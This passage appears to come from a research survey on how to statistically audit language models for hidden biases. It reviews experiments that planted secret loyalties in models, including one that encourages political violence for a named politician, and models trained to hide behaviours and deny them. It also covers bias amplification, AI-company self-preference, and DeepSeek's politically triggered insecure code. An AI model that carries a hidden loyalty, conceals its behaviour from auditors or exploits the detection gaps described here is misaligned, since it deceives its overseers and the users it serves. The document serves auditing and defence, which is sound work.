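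BAFA can greatly reduce the number of queries an audit needs. On CivilComments, a collection of online comments, the researchers audited a hate speech classifier in which they had planted a severe gap of about 0.14. BAFA needed 144 queries to bring the average error below 0.02, while sampling evenly across groups needed 5,956. On Bias-in-Bios, a set of short biographies, they audited GPT-4.1-mini without planting anything, and BAFA needed 340 queries while even sampling needed 1,748.

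At a looser error limit of 0.05, BAFA needed 148 queries on the biographies, compared with 212 for even sampling. That comparison means little, because the true gap was only 0.02 to 0.045, so an auditor who guessed zero without any queries would have met the limit. The researchers also measured error against a known answer, which a real auditor does not have, and BAFA has no guaranteed false alarm rate. For a targeted bias, the imitation models would have to learn a preference for one name, which is unlikely before the auditor has queried that name.

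### Looking for one rare biased coin

An auditor can also use the results so far to choose which vendor to test next. Mathematicians study this as the most biased coin problem. A bag holds unlimited coins, a small share of which are "heavy" (more likely to land heads), and the player wants to find one heavy coin in as few flips as possible. Here a coin represents a vendor and a flip represents a discordant pair.

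Chandrasekaran and Karp (2012), in *Finding a most biased coin with fewest flips*, prove that the best strategy is always to flip the coin with the highest likelihood ratio. An untouched coin has a ratio of 1, so the player abandons any coin as soon as its ratio falls below 1. If a share a of the coins is heavy and the player accepts a probability d of being wrong, the search ends when a ratio reaches:

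(1 − a) × (1 − d) ÷ (a × d)

With 2% of vendors favoured and a 5% risk of error, the threshold is 49 × 19 = 931. Under this rule, the auditor abandons a typical clean vendor after three or four discordant pairs. Finding one favoured vendor takes about 480 discordant pairs on average, or 2,400 probe pairs. That is a fifth of what Wald's test needs for the whole list. Chandrasekaran and Karp's general upper bound is far looser, at about 57,000 flips for the same case.

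The strategy is efficient because it abandons about 62% of the favoured vendors it tries and relies on finding another. That suits an auditor who needs one clear example of favouritism, but not one who wants to find all four vendors or certify the model. The auditor can also reach the end of a list of 200 and have to return to vendors abandoned earlier.

To use the rule, the auditor must know how common and how large the bias is. *On the Detection of Mixture Distributions* (Jamieson, Haas and Recht, 2016) studies the case where both are unknown. If every coin gets the same small number of flips, the required number of coins can grow with the square of 1 ÷ (share of heavy coins × squared gap between the two kinds). In the running example, a small number is up to about four discordant pairs per vendor. With so few, a model that favours four vendors in 200 looks much like one that tilts very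 slightly toward every tested vendor, since both give an overall split of 50.5:49.5.

Adaptive searches avoid most of this penalty. Jamieson and colleagues start by assuming that heavy coins are common or strongly biased. If the search finds nothing, they assume the coins are rarer and less biased and search again. Each round gets a smaller share of the allowed error than the last. The expected number of flips is only a logarithmic factor above what a player would need if they knew how common and how biased the heavy coins were.

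### Screening first and confirming with fresh data

A two-stage design is simpler and still saves more than half of the pairs. The auditor sends 100 pairs for each of the 200 vendors and keeps a vendor if at least 6 more pairs favour it than favour the control. On average, about 21 clean vendors and 3.4 of the 4 favoured ones pass this stage. The auditor then sends about 400 new pairs for each of the roughly 25 remaining vendors and runs a one-sided test on each at a level of 0.05 ÷ 25 = 0.002. A favoured vendor has an 80% chance of passing both stages, and the audit takes about 30,000 pairs.

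The confirmation must leave out the screening data because the auditor selected the survivors for their high scores. The clean survivors have an apparent bias of nearly 8 points in the screening pairs, all of it due to chance. Testing the 25 survivors at the 0.002 level on those same pairs amounts to testing all 200 vendors at that level, which would raise the chance of at least one false alarm from 5% to about 32%. The new pairs should also use new bids. If a clean vendor passed the screen because its name happened to suit a few of the bids, it would have the same advantage when those bids were repeated.

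An auditor can keep the screening data by correcting for all 200 vendors, including those dropped along the way, and by using thresholds that allow for several looks at the data.

### A staged search on seven models

*Biases in the Blind Spot* takes that approach in an automated search for biases that models do not mention in their written reasoning. The researchers tested seven models released in 2025: Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4.1, Grok 4.1 Fast, Gemini 2.5 Flash, QwQ-32B, Gemma 3 12B and Gemma 3 27B. Each model decided on 1,336 job applications, 2,500 loan applications and 1,500 university applications.

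A language model first reads 30 applications per task and proposes concepts that might sway a decision, such as the applicant's gender or the formality of the writing. A second model rewrites each application in two versions, one that strengthens the concept and one that weakens or removes it. A third model checks that nothing else important has changed. This check removed 42% of the candidate concepts. The audited model then decides on both versions, and McNemar's test compares the pairs in which its decisions differ. The researchers discard a concept if the audited model cites it as a reason in more than 30% of the relevant responses.

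Testing starts with 200 applications and grows over four to six stages. At each stage, a concept counts as significant if it crosses the O'Brien–Fleming threshold. A futility rule drops it if, after at least 25 discordant pairs, its chance of ever reaching significance is below 1%. The Bonferroni correction covers every concept that enters the statistical tests, typically 30 to 190 per model, so the final threshold for each is between 0.0003 and 0.0016.

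The stopping rule is slightly too lenient because it compares each stage's p-value with the total false alarm rate allowed up to that stage, even though earlier stages have already used part of it. With five equal stages and a 5% level, the actual false alarm rate would be about 6%. At the strict thresholds the researchers used, it would exceed the intended rate by less than a tenth of that rate.

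In the hiring task, 90 concepts entered the pipeline for Gemma 3 12B. The model openly cited 63 of them, the futility rule dropped 19, and 7 ran to the end without reaching significance. The researchers reported the remaining concept as a hidden bias. Among the 52 biases they reported over all models and tasks, every gender bias favoured women, and every racial or ethnic bias favoured minorities. The others included preferences for Spanish speakers, fluent English and formal writing.

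The project cost about $5,000, or $97 per reported bias. Early stopping cut the average number of pairs per concept by about 40% and the total cost by about a third. Wald's test saves over 80% in the vendor example because it drops clean vendors at a likelihood ratio of 0.2. The pipeline's futility rule drops a concept only when it has almost no chance of success, so it saves less but misses fewer real biases.

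The tests that ran longest used 766 to 2,500 pairs per concept, and the researchers calculated what such samples can detect. Their figures assume 20% discordance and 80% power:

| Pairs | Minimum detectable effect at 5% level | At 0.5% level | At 0.1% level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 8.9 points | 11.5 | 13.1 |
| 400 | 6.3 | 8.2 | 9.2 |
| 800 | 4.4 | 5.8 | 6.5 |
| 1,600 | 3.1 | 4.1 | 4.6 |

The reported biases average 3.4 points, below every figure in the last column. With 1,600 pairs and a 0.1% significance level, a true bias of that size would be detected about 40% of the time if discordance were 20%, and 84% of the time if it were 10%. The observed discordance was 5% to 20%, so the pipeline probably missed many biases as large as those it found. When the researchers repeated the loan audit of Gemma 3 12B with five random seeds, they found a gender bias every time but a bias toward ethnic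 minorities only twice.

A robustness check supports the same conclusion. The researchers tested nine hiring concepts on all the applications with Gemma 3 12B, without early stopping. The four concepts that the pipeline had reported as biases shifted decisions by an average of 1.6 points, and the five it had not reported shifted them by an average of 2.0.

The 17 intervals that include zero are weaker evidence against the reported biases than they appear, because they were computed without the pairing that the significance test uses. Five of the 27 intervals in the published selection include zero, and three of those five are for biases whose tests stopped early because the evidence was so strong. For Claude Sonnet 4's preference for minority religions in loan decisions, the published interval runs from 0.4 to 7.0 points, but the p-value of about one in a million implies a paired interval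 of roughly 2.2 to 5.2. The sizes of biases found by early stopping are still likely to be too high, because a test stops early when chance has pushed the observed effect upward.

Two side experiments show the danger of reading too much into first-stage results. To learn why QwQ-32B preferred Spanish speakers, the researchers tested four languages on four other models with 200 pairs each. Four of the 16 results had p-values below 0.05, three of them for Spanish, but none survived the full procedure. They also searched over 281 concepts on Gemma-2-9B and reported one significant result, a preference for smaller loans relative to income. Its p-value of 0.001 is above their threshold of 0.00018, so it should not count as significant.

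The researchers also tested the pipeline on known biases by instructing Gemma 3 27B to always approve one kind of applicant, always reject the other, and hide that it was doing so. The pipeline found 34 of 40 such biases, and the six misses came from the step that checks the model's stated reasons. Because the instructed biases were so large, this result is little evidence of the pipeline's power to detect small effects.

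As it stands, the pipeline would be unlikely to find a bias toward one company. Its instructions specify general categories instead of exact values and forbid named entities in the proposed edits. The researchers allow auditors to supply their own list of concepts, so the staged tests could run on vendors, but the auditor would have to list them.

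## Experiments on models with a planted bias

Auditors of ordinary models rarely learn whether they missed a bias. Researchers can measure how often audits miss a bias by training one into a model and counting how many audits find it. The detection rate directly measures an audit's power against that bias, and it reflects failures that no sample size formula can predict.

### A loyalty to one politician

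Lamerton and Roger planted a narrow loyalty to one politician in Qwen-2.5 models with 1.5, 7 and 32 billion parameters. When a user wants to take extreme action to benefit that politician, the model encourages violence or sabotage. In 200 new conversations that met this condition, the three models showed the loyal behavior 70.0%, 69.5% and 70.0% of the time. When the extreme user supported a different politician, they showed it at most once in 100 conversations.

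The researchers then audited the models at five levels of knowledge, using five techniques at each level. They asked the model directly, supplied the first words of its answer, supplied the start of a "hidden" scratchpad, removed the chat format, or let the model write the user's messages as well as its own. Each technique had ten prompts, and the model answered each prompt three times, for 30 completions per technique and 150 per level. An answer counted as a detection only if it displayed the loyal behavior or described the loyalty correctly, and the researchers checked every positive by hand.

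| What the auditor knows | Detections in 150 completions, 1.5B | 7B | 32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models can have hidden objectives | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Models can have secret loyalties | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| The activation condition | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| The politician | 7 | 5 | 9 |
| The condition and the politician | 7 | 20 | 25 |

When the auditor knew only the politician, the detection rate for a single technique ranged from 0% to 17%. The highest rate came from asking the 7B model directly, which worked 5 times in 30. Untrained versions of the models produced no detections at any level. Comparing 5 in 30 with 0 in 30 gives a p-value of 0.052 in Fisher's exact test, so even the best single result narrowly missed the usual 0.05 threshold for distinguishing a trained model from an untrained one. Across all techniques and model sizes, the trained models produced 21 detections in 450 completions and the untrained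 models produced none in 450, a difference far larger than chance would explain.

### Too few probes or the wrong probes

Some of the zeros behind this table may only reflect small samples. If a technique reveals the loyalty 5% of the time, there is a 21% chance that none of 30 independent completions will reveal it. The completions here came from only ten prompts, so they were not independent. If the three completions for each prompt always agreed, the chance of a miss would be 60%. When auditors knew the politician, 8 of the 15 combinations of technique and model size produced no detections, and a larger sample would probably turn some of those zeros into low positive rates.

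A larger sample would not have helped the auditors who did not know which politician the model was trained to favor. They asked general questions about loyalty, such as whom the model secretly served and when. The trained behavior appears only when a user is ready to do something extreme for that politician. Auditors who knew this condition could mention it in a question, but asking about such users does not meet the condition.

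Lamerton and Roger trained four more 7B models with different mixes of training data. Including these, seven models produced 3,150 completions at the first three levels of knowledge, with no detections. Because those completions came from only 150 different prompts, they are strong evidence that those prompts do not work but weak evidence about any others.

A very small sample would have been enough to detect the bias if the conversations had met its condition. If an auditor wrote such conversations and sent each one twice, once with the politician's name and once with another politician's, about 70% of the pairs would be discordant, nearly all in the same direction. An exact McNemar test on ten pairs would then have about 85% power.

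The two problems need different remedies. Suppose one in 1,000 of the prompts an auditor might write would meet the activation condition. A set of ten prompts then has a 1% chance of including at least one that does, and repeating those prompts doesn't raise that chance. A set of 1,000 different prompts has a 63% chance.

More probes also help if the bias sometimes appears when its condition is not met. In conversations that were about the politician a model favored but did not meet the condition, the three models still showed the loyal behavior 1.5% to 2.5% of the time. At a rate of 2%, about 150 different conversations of this kind would give a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. To write them, an auditor needs to know the politician's name but not the condition.

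An auditor that is told the condition for a behavior may still fail to meet it. The researchers also used Petri, an automated auditor that holds long conversations with a model, and told it both the politician and the condition. In 20 audits per model, Petri brought out the loyal behavior 40% to 50% of the time in the three main models. In the three models whose loyalty examples made up 3% to 12.5% of the training data, it succeeded in 3 of 60 audits, although these models showed the behavior in 56% to 65% of the researchers' own test conversations. These models seem to have learned a narrower condition than the one in Petri's instructions.

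### Untrained models that looked loyal

In the same Petri audits, the untrained 1.5B model produced loyal-looking answers in 14 of 20 cases, and the trained one in 8 of 20. The untrained model helped extremists who asked for help. The trained model's training data included many refusals, which may have made it more careful. With 20 audits each, even this 30-percentage-point gap has a p-value of 0.11.

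The remedy is to add a control name, as in any paired audit. Lamerton and Roger gave the auditor full knowledge of the 7B model's loyalty, ran the five fixed-prompt techniques, and then repeated the audit with four other politicians in place of the one the model was loyal to. With 50 completions per name, the detection rate was 18% for the real politician and 4% to 8% for the others. The difference is in the expected direction, but even the largest gap, between 18% and 4%, has a p-value of 0.051. Separating 18% from 8% with 80% power would take about 170 completions per name.

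The choice of control can also hide a bias. One of the extra 7B models was trained only on examples of loyal behavior, without any examples of refusing to help other politicians' supporters. It showed the behavior in 77% of conversations about the target politician and 19% of conversations about others, although the researchers think the second figure is closer to 13% after correcting for the judge's errors. It showed the behavior in 9 of 17 conversations about one politician of a similar political type and in none of 11 about a more distant one. An auditor who chose the similar politician as the control would measure an effect of about 24 percentage points, compared with 77 using the more distant one.

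Auditors can also read the training data instead of questioning the model. Lamerton and Roger took 100 random transcripts from each of three data sets, in which 12.5%, 6.25% and 3.125% of the examples taught the loyalty, and asked Claude Haiku 4.5 to rate how concerning each transcript was. Among the transcripts with the highest rating, 5 of 7, 3 of 5 and 1 of 3 were loyalty examples. The paper describes this as a loss of precision at lower fractions, but the counts are too small to establish a trend. The 95% confidence interval for 1 in 3 runs from about 1% to 91%.

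The monitor also gave lower ratings to more than half of the roughly 22 loyalty examples expected in such samples. That matters little here, because one transcript in which an assistant coaches a user in political violence would justify an investigation, and an auditor with the data can check thousands. But an auditor who can only question the model cannot use this method, and a careful attacker could use training examples that look harmless.

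### Testing both sides of a condition

An auditor who suspects that a certain condition triggers misbehavior can compare prompts that meet the condition with prompts that do not. *One-Sided Gates*, a project from Apart Research's *Secret Loyalties Hackathon* (2026), shows that the choice of comparison prompts matters. The project trained Qwen2.5-7B models to recommend an invented software vendor, Quillory, to users in regulated industries such as banking and healthcare. The five competing vendors are also invented, so a model with no preference should choose Quillory one time in six, and a simple text match can score the answers.

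The project published its models, each with a page of results, under the account name bookxd. *r2_data* (bookxd, 2026) covers a model trained on 6,793 conversations, and *r2_rep* (bookxd, 2026) covers one trained for just as long on 1,372 conversations, each repeated more often. *c0_matched* (bookxd, 2026) covers a control model with no loyalty. The tests change one detail in each of 59 prompts that name no industry, then compare the two versions with an exact McNemar test.

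| | Many conversations | Repeated conversations | No loyalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quillory's share, no industry named | 79.7% | 59.3% | 17.2% |
| Change for regulated industries seen in training | −1.7 points (p = 1.00) | +16.9 (p = 0.04) | −1.7 (p = 1.00) |
| Change for other regulated industries | −5.2 (p = 0.58) | +8.5 (p = 0.40) | +5.2 (p = 0.55) |
| Change for unregulated industries | −37.3 (p = 0.00003) | −13.6 (p = 0.12) | −3.4 (p = 0.69) |
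| Change for an irrelevant detail | 0.0 (p = 1.00) | −13.6 (p = 0.15) | +3.5 (p = 0.77) |

The usual test compares prompts that meet the condition with neutral ones. It detects no conditional preference in the model trained on many conversations, because that model recommends Quillory to neutral users about as often as to bankers. The model recommends it less often only to users in unregulated industries, such as landscape gardening. Across four training configurations, comparing neutral prompts only with those from users in regulated industries detects a conditional preference in one configuration, while also comparing them with prompts from users in unregulated industries detects it in all four.

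An auditor who tested only one group of users would still detect the bias, but not the condition it depends on. Even among users in unregulated industries, this model recommended Quillory about 42% of the time, far above one in six. With only these users, the auditor would underestimate the bias by more than half.

The 13.6-point drop in the second model is a net change of 8 out of 59 prompts, and the p-value corresponds to 20 discordant pairs that split 14:6. If the true effect were that large, a test with 59 prompts would have only about 40% power, and reaching 80% power would take about 145 prompts. More prompts alone would not be enough, because an irrelevant detail lowered Quillory's share by the same 13.6 points. The auditor would also have to show that naming an unregulated industry has a larger effect than naming something irrelevant.

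The project trained the control model three times with different random seeds, and one of the three showed a significant conditional preference, which was a false alarm. This is unsurprising with five tests per model. If all 15 tests were independent and each had a 5% false alarm rate, there would be a 54% chance of at least one false alarm. After a Bonferroni correction for the five tests on each model, the 37.3-point drop remains significant, but the 16.9-point rise does not.

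The result may also reflect a real quirk that the model acquired by chance in training. McNemar's test accounts for variation between prompts but not between training runs, so a significant result for one trained model does not show that someone planted the condition.

bookxd also warns that a condition can change which vendor is the natural choice. Adding one clause that hinted at a vendor's advertised strength raised that vendor's share by up to 41.5 points in a model with no loyalty. The project handles this by subtracting the control model's response to the same edit. Auditors of deployed models have no such control, but they can swap the vendors' names and keep the product descriptions fixed within each condition.

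These results come from one base model and one fictional market. The models were not trained to evade detection, so a model trained to do so could be harder to catch.

### Agents that guess what to look for

An auditor who does not know the entity or the condition needs a way to generate guesses. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) tested automated auditors on 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each of which had one of 14 hidden behaviors and was trained not to admit it. An agent built on Claude Haiku 4.5 questioned the model and submitted ten guesses. The audit succeeded if another language model judged that at least one guess described the planted behavior. The agent audited every model 16 times with each set of tools.

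With ordinary chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of audits, but the rate varied greatly by behavior. It reliably found behaviors that appear in almost any conversation, such as flattery, self-promotion and attempts to bond with the user. The table gives four other cases. The first two rows combine results from all four models that have the behavior, and the last two each cover a single model.

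| Hidden behavior | Successes with ordinary chat | Successes with an added tool |
|---|---|---|
| Withholds information that could be used to harm animals | 60 of 64 | 37 of 64, with summaries of Petri audits |
| Agrees with users who are wrong | 17 of 64 | 41 of 64, with summaries of Petri audits |
| Criticises specific AI regulations | 1 of 16 | 15 of 16, with batches of prompts that supply the start of the answer |
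| Gives Anthropic researchers only positive feedback | Rare | 15 of 16, with user messages written by the model |

The last row is the closest to a targeted bias, and it shows how a tool can solve the problem of wrong probes. The tool made the model write users' messages, and in many of them the user claimed to work at Anthropic. This suggested the activation condition to the agent, which then compared how the model treated users from different AI companies. Lamerton and Roger tried a simpler version of this technique, but it revealed nothing until the auditor could name the politician.

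Results also depended on how the models were trained. Averaged over all tools, the agent succeeded in 51.3% of audits when a model had learned its behavior from documents describing it and had the weaker training against confessing. The agent succeeded in 22.2% of audits when a model had learned from example conversations and had the stronger training against confessing, and no tool improved on ordinary chat by more than 2.1 points for these models.

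Agents sometimes had the evidence and still guessed wrong. One model grows more enthusiastic as a conversation goes on. The Petri summaries described this, but the agent mistook it for sycophancy. The summaries also distracted the agent from questions that would have worked, which explains the drop in the first row of the table.

With only 16 audits per model, the rates for individual models are imprecise. Giving the agent a tool that reads the model's internal features raised its successes on AI regulation from 1 to 8 of 16 (p = 0.016). But the benchmark allows 672 such comparisons between a tool and ordinary chat, so up to ten results that strong could arise by chance. The increase from 1 to 15 is far too large to be explained by chance, even with that many comparisons.

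AuditBench also doesn't measure a false alarm rate. Every model in it has a planted behavior, and the agent submits ten guesses whatever it finds, so an audit can count as a success even if nine of the guesses are wrong. A better design would treat the ten guesses as a first stage and then test each one with fresh probes.

In the 200-vendor example, testing ten suspected vendors at a corrected 5% level takes about 2,700 probe pairs, compared with 81,000 for the whole list. If an agent included a given favoured vendor in its ten guesses as often as it succeeded with ordinary chat, and the follow-up test of those ten had 80% power, the audit would detect that vendor about 28% of the time.

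### Amplifying a faint bias before the audit

All the audits discussed so far question the suspected model directly. In *Distill to Detect*, Talaei, Chinta and colleagues (2026) first build a second model in which the bias is easier to see. They planted a preference for owls in one copy of Llama 3.2 3B and a preference for the soft drink Fanta in another by training each on text that contained only number sequences. A monitor reading that text would have found nothing suspicious. The models expressed their preferences when asked about animals or soft drinks, but almost never on other subjects.

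The auditor needs the original model that the suspected model was made from, and access to the probabilities both assign to each possible next word. The auditor freezes the original model and attaches a small trainable add-on, called a cartridge, which works like 16 extra words at the start of every prompt. The auditor then trains the cartridge on 5,000 everyday instructions so that the combined model matches the suspected model's probabilities as closely as possible.

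The cartridge is too small to copy every difference between the two models, so it captures mainly the strongest and most consistent one. In the suspected model, other small changes had kept the preference from surfacing on unrelated subjects. The cartridge drops many of those changes, so the preference appears more openly. The researchers ran Petri and the AuditBench agent 30 times each on the suspected models and on the amplified ones. They gave Petri special instructions to look for preferences.

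| Planted preference and auditor | Detected before amplification | Detected after |
|---|---|---|
| Owls, Petri | 37% | 70% |
| Owls, AuditBench agent | 13% | 30% |
| Fanta, Petri | 33% | 100% |
| Fanta, AuditBench agent | 17% | 67% |

Both improvements for Fanta are far larger than chance would likely produce. For owls, the improvement has a p-value of 0.02 with Petri but 0.21 with the AuditBench agent. The method also worked on Qwen3-4B, where Petri's detection rate rose from 12% to 40% for owls and from 8% to 47% for Fanta. After the researchers trained an owl model further on mathematics problems, Petri still detected the amplified preference in 28 of 30 audits. Larger add-ons learned both the preference and the suspected model's tendency not to express it, so they improved detection much less or not at all.

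Amplification increases the effect itself, whereas extra probes only reduce the noise around it. At the same discordance rate, amplifying a 2-point bias to 10 points would cut the number of probe pairs needed by a factor of 25. The reduction can be even larger when the bias depends on the topic. If only one prompt in 20 concerns the right topic, amplification that made the full bias appear on every prompt would cut the number of pairs by a factor of 400.

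Access to the probabilities alone would not identify the bias. On ordinary conversations, Lamerton and Roger's 7B model differs from its original by an average of 0.0043 nats per token (a nat is a unit of information, and a token is a short piece of text). An auditor who could read both models' probabilities would need only about 1,900 tokens for Wald's likelihood ratio to pass the limit of 3,200 used in the vendor example. But this would show only that somebody had changed the model, which the auditor usually knows already. Amplification is useful because it can reveal which preference the change introduced.

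The cartridge method needs a check for false alarms. Any two versions of a model differ in some way, and a cartridge will amplify the strongest difference even if it is harmless. The auditor should therefore put models with known, harmless changes through the same procedure. Talaei and colleagues also suggest trying five cartridge sizes and reporting the strongest result. An auditor who does so should correct for having run five tests.

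The size of an amplified bias does not indicate its size in the model that people use, so once amplification has suggested a name, the auditor should test that name on the suspected model with new probe pairs. In one version of the experiment, the suspected model answered "owl" to 94% of questions about its favourite animal, so a few such questions would confirm the finding. Although the bias was large, it was hard to find because the auditor did not know the topic. Talaei and colleagues expect the cartridge to fail when a bias is below some strength even on its own topic.

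### From planted biases to others

An audit that misses a strong planted bias under favourable conditions is unlikely to find a weaker one of the same kind, so a miss can prove that the audit is inadequate. A successful audit is harder to interpret because most planted biases are large. The politician's supporters received the loyal response in 70% of matching conversations, and Quillory's share was up to 63 points too high. The unplanted biases listed in *Biases in the Blind Spot* average 3.4 points. A tool that finds a preference for Fanta in 30 audits out of 30 may still have little power to detect a 3.4-point bias.

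Planting a bias may make it easier to find. Sheshadri and colleagues point out that narrow training changes a small, recognisable part of a model, while a bias that develops during ordinary training may be more spread out. Talaei and colleagues built their method for biases that form one coherent shift, and they expect it to work less well on others, such as political framing. Yet many models with planted biases are also trained not to disclose them, and a model with an accidental bias would not have had this training. Direct questions may still fail to reveal an accidental bias, because a model may be unable to describe a tendency it was never taught to recognise.

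Accidental biases may also have less precise boundaries. The model trained only on loyal examples extended its loyalty to similar politicians. Training taught the model to refuse them only when the data included such refusals. Ordinary text contains no such refusals to confine a bias to one name. If an accidental bias spreads to similar entities, an auditor has more chances to notice it but will find it harder to choose a control that the bias doesn't affect.

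Researchers have so far planted only a few kinds of loyalty. *A research agenda for secret loyalties* classifies loyalties by how broad the activation condition is and how freely the model chooses its actions. Lamerton and Roger's models are near the narrow end of both scales, with one condition and one kind of harmful response. A more capable model could judge for itself when and how to help its principal. The loyalty would then show in more situations, but a scoring rule written for one kind of favour would miss the others.

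Experiments with planted biases cannot show how common such biases are, because the researchers decide which models to bias. Estimating their prevalence requires auditing many deployed models.

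## Audits of deployed models

Nobody knows in advance what a deployed model's biases are, so readers have to judge a reported bias by its sample, significance threshold and controls. One such report concerns DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025. A US congressman used the report to argue that China's government threatens American security.

### Political triggers in DeepSeek's code

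CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025) found that DeepSeek-R1 writes less secure code when its instructions mention topics that the Chinese Communist Party probably considers sensitive. CrowdStrike, an American cybersecurity company, wrote 50 coding tasks and varied only who the code was for. It tested 121 configurations, one of them with no added detail, and sent each task five times in each configuration. Another language model scored the 30,250 responses for security flaws. The code was vulnerable in 19% of cases with no added detail and in 27.2% when it was for an industrial control system based in Tibet.

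CrowdStrike says that several details had statistically significant effects, but it gives no test, p-value or correction for multiple comparisons. The significance calculations below are therefore reconstructed from its published rates, assuming 250 responses per rate (50 tasks, each run five times). The Tibet figure fits this assumption, since 27.2% is exactly 68 out of 250.

The difference of 8.2 points is about 2.2 standard errors from zero, which gives a p-value of 0.03. Fisher's exact test gives 0.03 or 0.04, depending on whether the rounded 19% stands for 47 or 48 vulnerable responses. The result would be significant at the 5% level on its own, but the audit allows 120 comparisons with the baseline, and a Bonferroni correction lowers the threshold to about 0.0004. Even if none of the details mattered, three or four of the 120 comparisons would be expected to have p-values of 0.03 or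 less. If the true rate were 19% in every configuration, the highest observed rate among the 120 would still be about 25% by chance.

With 250 responses per configuration and the corrected threshold, the minimum detectable effect is about 17 percentage points, a rise from 19% to 36%. Detecting a rise of 8.2 points with 80% power would take about 1,000 responses per configuration.

The evidence weakens further because the five responses to each task are probably correlated, since some tasks lead to insecure code almost every time. If the intraclass correlation is 0.2, the design effect is 1.8 and the p-value rises to 0.10. If it is 0.5, the p-value rises to 0.21. Both configurations used the same 50 tasks, so comparing the configurations task by task would recover some of the lost precision. It would recover all of the loss only if the tasks' true vulnerability rates in the two configurations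 were correlated at 0.8 or higher. CrowdStrike does not report results by task.

Pooling related configurations would be a much better test. CrowdStrike lists 12 general settings and 9 geopolitical phrases, with "none" included in both counts, and 13 named organisations. Combining every setting with every phrase gives 108 configurations, and adding the 13 organisations gives exactly 121. Tibet therefore probably appears in 12 configurations, with 3,000 responses in total.

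An analyst could compare those 3,000 responses with the 3,000 that have the same settings but no geopolitical phrase. The correction would then cover 8 phrases instead of 120 configurations, and the minimum detectable effect would fall to about 4 points, or somewhat more if the effect varies between tasks. If the rate were 27.2% in all 12 Tibet configurations, the difference would be more than seven standard errors. If the rate rose only for the industrial control system, the pooled difference would be 0.7 points, which could plausibly be due to chance.

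Uren (2025), in the Lawfare article *DeepSeek and Musk's Grok Both Toe the Party Line*, suspects that CrowdStrike picked out its most striking results. He notes that the company gives the rate for one very specific scenario but not for Taiwan, Hong Kong or Tibet in other settings. Publishing all 121 rates would show whether CrowdStrike was selective.

Those rates would also show how much the results vary for no political reason, because many of the added details are neutral, such as the name of a retail or car company. *From Leniency to Suspicion* (2026) studied how training changes which speakers a model believes. It found that training changed the model's reaction to a favourite-colour emoji in a speaker's profile as much as its reaction to the speaker's job. It recommends including several irrelevant details in every audit and testing each suspected bias against them.

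CrowdStrike compared its judge model's scores with a person's on 85 responses and found that the judge identified vulnerable code with 91% accuracy. Because this sample contains fewer than one response per configuration, it cannot show whether the judge makes the same errors on code for Tibetan customers as on other code.

The evidence on refusals is much stronger. DeepSeek-R1 refused 45% of requests to write code for Falun Gong, a religious movement banned in China, while Western models almost always complied. An auditor could detect an effect of this size with a tenth of CrowdStrike's sample. If the model refused 11 of 25 requests for Falun Gong and none of 25 neutral requests, the p-value would be 0.0002, below even the corrected threshold. CrowdStrike ran the model's published weights without an outside filter, so the refusals come from the model itself.

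Frequent refusals also make the security results for Falun Gong harder to interpret. If the model refuses nearly half of the requests, the vulnerability rate is measured only on the code it wrote, and those tasks may be easier or harder than the ones it refused.

### Why the audit needs a comparison model

CrowdStrike changed a detail that should not affect how secure the code is. Auditors who ask whether a model favours its own maker have a harder problem, because companies differ in more than their names. If a Google model recommends Google's cloud service, it may be favouring its maker, or Google's service may be the usual choice for that task. A control entity such as Amazon cannot separate the two explanations. The auditor also needs a comparison model from another company, which answers the same prompts:

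own-maker bias = tested model's preference for its maker over the control − comparison model's preference for the same company over the same control

*The Invisible Hand* (2025) found that models writing code strongly prefer particular providers, such as Google, and sometimes replace the service in a user's code with one from a preferred provider. Suppose independent models choose Google for 60% of tasks and a Google model chooses it for 65%. A larger sample would make the 65% estimate more precise, but finding the Google model's 5-point bias toward its own maker requires comparing it with the independent models.

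Comparing a model with a second one adds the second model's noise. In the vendor example, detecting a 10-point difference takes about 314 probe pairs from each model, compared with 157 pairs when the auditor tests one model alone. Subtracting one model's result from the other's also removes any bias they share. If every model favours Google equally, the measured own-maker bias is zero, even though Google's competitors still lose business.

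### Cloud services in generated code

*Do LLMs Favor Their Providers?* (Catal, Wolf and colleagues, 2026) applied this design to 20 kinds of programming task that need an outside service, such as file storage or translation. It tested ten models whose makers own or are closely tied to one of five sets of services, and compared them with models from DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI. In one messaging task, Amazon's models chose Amazon's service and every other model chose Google's, so a Google model's choice of Google there is not evidence that it favors its maker.

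Each model wrote 1,200 pieces of code, completing 80 subtasks five times in each of three prompt formats. Six of the ten models chose their makers' services significantly more often than the comparison models did. The largest differences were 18.8 points for Gemini 2.5 Flash, 12.2 for Amazon's Nova Pro and 7.9 for GPT-5.4 Mini.

The bias was usually larger when the models worked as agents to write a ten-file project. It reached 39.2 points for Gemini 2.5 Flash, and Gemini 2.5 Pro went from a slight bias against Google's services to a 16.3-point bias in favour of them. An audit that used only single requests would have missed this pro-Google bias in Gemini 2.5 Pro, however many requests it sent.

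The size of the bias also depended on the prompt. When an agent's prompt listed the documented alternatives, Nova Pro's bias fell from 51.0 to 10.6 points, but Gemini 2.5 Pro's rose from 13.1 to 19.6.

Catal and colleagues did not treat the five repeats of a prompt, or the files in one agent's project, as independent when they calculated uncertainty. But their intervals treat the 20 kinds of task and the three comparison models as fixed. The large effects would probably remain with different comparison models, but effects of a few points might not.

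A placebo test would help. The auditor would apply the same calculation to DeepSeek's model as if Google had made it, using the other two independent models for comparison. If independent models often differed by 5 points, a 5-point result for a Google model would mean little.

### Controversies about AI companies

Finke and Casper's preregistered audit is the most thorough test so far of whether models favour the companies that made them. They tested 21 models from seven companies on 206 negative news stories about those companies. For each story, they asked some of 25 questions, such as whether the story was accurate or whether it was a reason to cancel a subscription. Judge models scored each answer from 1 to 5 for how favourable it was to the company.

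The analysis adjusts for differences in how lenient the models and judges are, how mild the stories are, and which questions are asked. It then estimates how much more favourably a company's models treat stories about that company than other models do, compared with the same difference for stories about other companies. A value of 1 would mean that a model is always as favourable as possible to its maker and as unfavourable as possible to other companies.

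| Company | Own-maker bias | 95% confidence interval | Equivalent on the 5-point scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| xAI | 0.148 | 0.135 to 0.161 | 0.59 |
| DeepSeek | 0.082 | 0.065 to 0.099 | 0.33 |
| Anthropic | 0.047 | 0.031 to 0.064 | 0.19 |
| OpenAI | 0.036 | 0.023 to 0.048 | 0.14 |
| Alibaba | 0.004 | −0.015 to 0.022 | 0.02 |
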